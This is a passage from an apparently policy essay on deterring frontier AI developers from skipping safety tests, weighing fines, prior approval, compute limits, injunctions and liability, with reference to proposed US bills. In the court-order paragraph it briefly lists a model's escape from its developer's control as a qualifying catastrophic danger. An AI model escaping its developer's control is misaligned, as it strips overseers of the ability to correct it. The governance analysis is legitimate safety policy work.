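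The other consideration is cost. Shavell points out that putting a police officer in every car would prevent bad driving but cost far too much, so the state fines bad drivers instead. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so the equivalent for AI, evaluators working permanently inside each company, would cost little compared with the stakes. Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to accept such evaluators. Shavell describes much of his account of existing law as conjecture, but the argument for choosing prevention here does not depend on that account.

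Prevention sometimes fails, so it still needs a fine behind it. Suppose the authorities have a chance s of stopping a hidden run before it yields any lead, and they fine the developer S whenever they stop one. The developer complies when

s × S > (1 − s) × G.

This is the earlier condition for surrendered profits, except that the developer never gets the lead. With a $2.1 billion fine, s must exceed 98 percent if the gain is $100 billion, and 49 percent if it is $2 billion, the lowest estimate. People who say that only prevention works for the largest stakes are right that fines are not enough, but prevention would have to be nearly perfect if the prize were as large as $10 trillion.

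### Approval, compute limits and court orders

Under a fine, a developer that skips a test gains time until somebody notices. If training requires approval, skipping the test delays the developer, because it cannot lawfully start without the results. An approval rule does nothing about a developer that trains without applying, so its value depends on whether the authorities can detect large clusters of chips in use. They probably can for the biggest training runs, but detection becomes harder as better algorithms reduce the computing power needed.

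A limit on computing power is easier to check than a safety case, but the regulator has to set the limit without knowing how dangerous a run of that size is. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, finds the same difficulty in proposals to cap the risk each company may create in a month, for example at 1 percent. The protection gained from extra time depends on how productive safety research is, and the regulator must write the rule before anyone knows that.

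A regulator that relies on court orders has less to do in advance but more to do when a danger arises. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress. The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and no other agency could suspend one. The danger would have to be foreseeable, imminent and as large as a catastrophe under SB 53 (over $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or badly hurt). It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Outside evaluators would have to report an imminent risk of this kind within 72 hours.

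A judge would help guard against mistakes and political pressure, but the test for granting an injunction fits the one-point lead poorly. Shavell observes that courts usually issue injunctions against activity that is continuing or has already done harm, which gives them confidence that it is undesirable. A developer that has skipped its tests has produced no evidence of danger, so the more a company had hidden, the harder it would be for the government to get an injunction against it.

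Senators discussed a different approach in September 2026. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer is taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). If a developer had to supply the proof, a missing test would count against it, and the government would not have to show that the untested model was dangerous.

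*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar position using a model of the AI race. It makes developers liable for deploying an advanced system without a safety certificate. The liability has to apply at deployment because, after an existential catastrophe, no court would be left to collect anything beyond the collateral the developer had already posted.

The power to stop a company is also easier to abuse than the power to fine it. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* warns that a body with strong powers over frontier developers could retaliate against those that fall out of political favour or use safety reports to spy on their capabilities. In the earlier example, a wrongful two-month halt costs a compliant developer $2 billion in sales, about as much as the maximum European fine of $2.1 billion, and lets its rivals pull ahead. These risks are a good reason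 to require prior approval only for the largest training runs and to give developers a quick appeal.

Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that combining liability with regulation is generally better than relying on either alone, because regulators know too little about risks and liability is too weak a deterrent when companies may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. For the one-point lead, an approval rule would stop the runs that the authorities can see. Damages would still give the developer a reason to guard against dangers the regulator missed when it approved the run.
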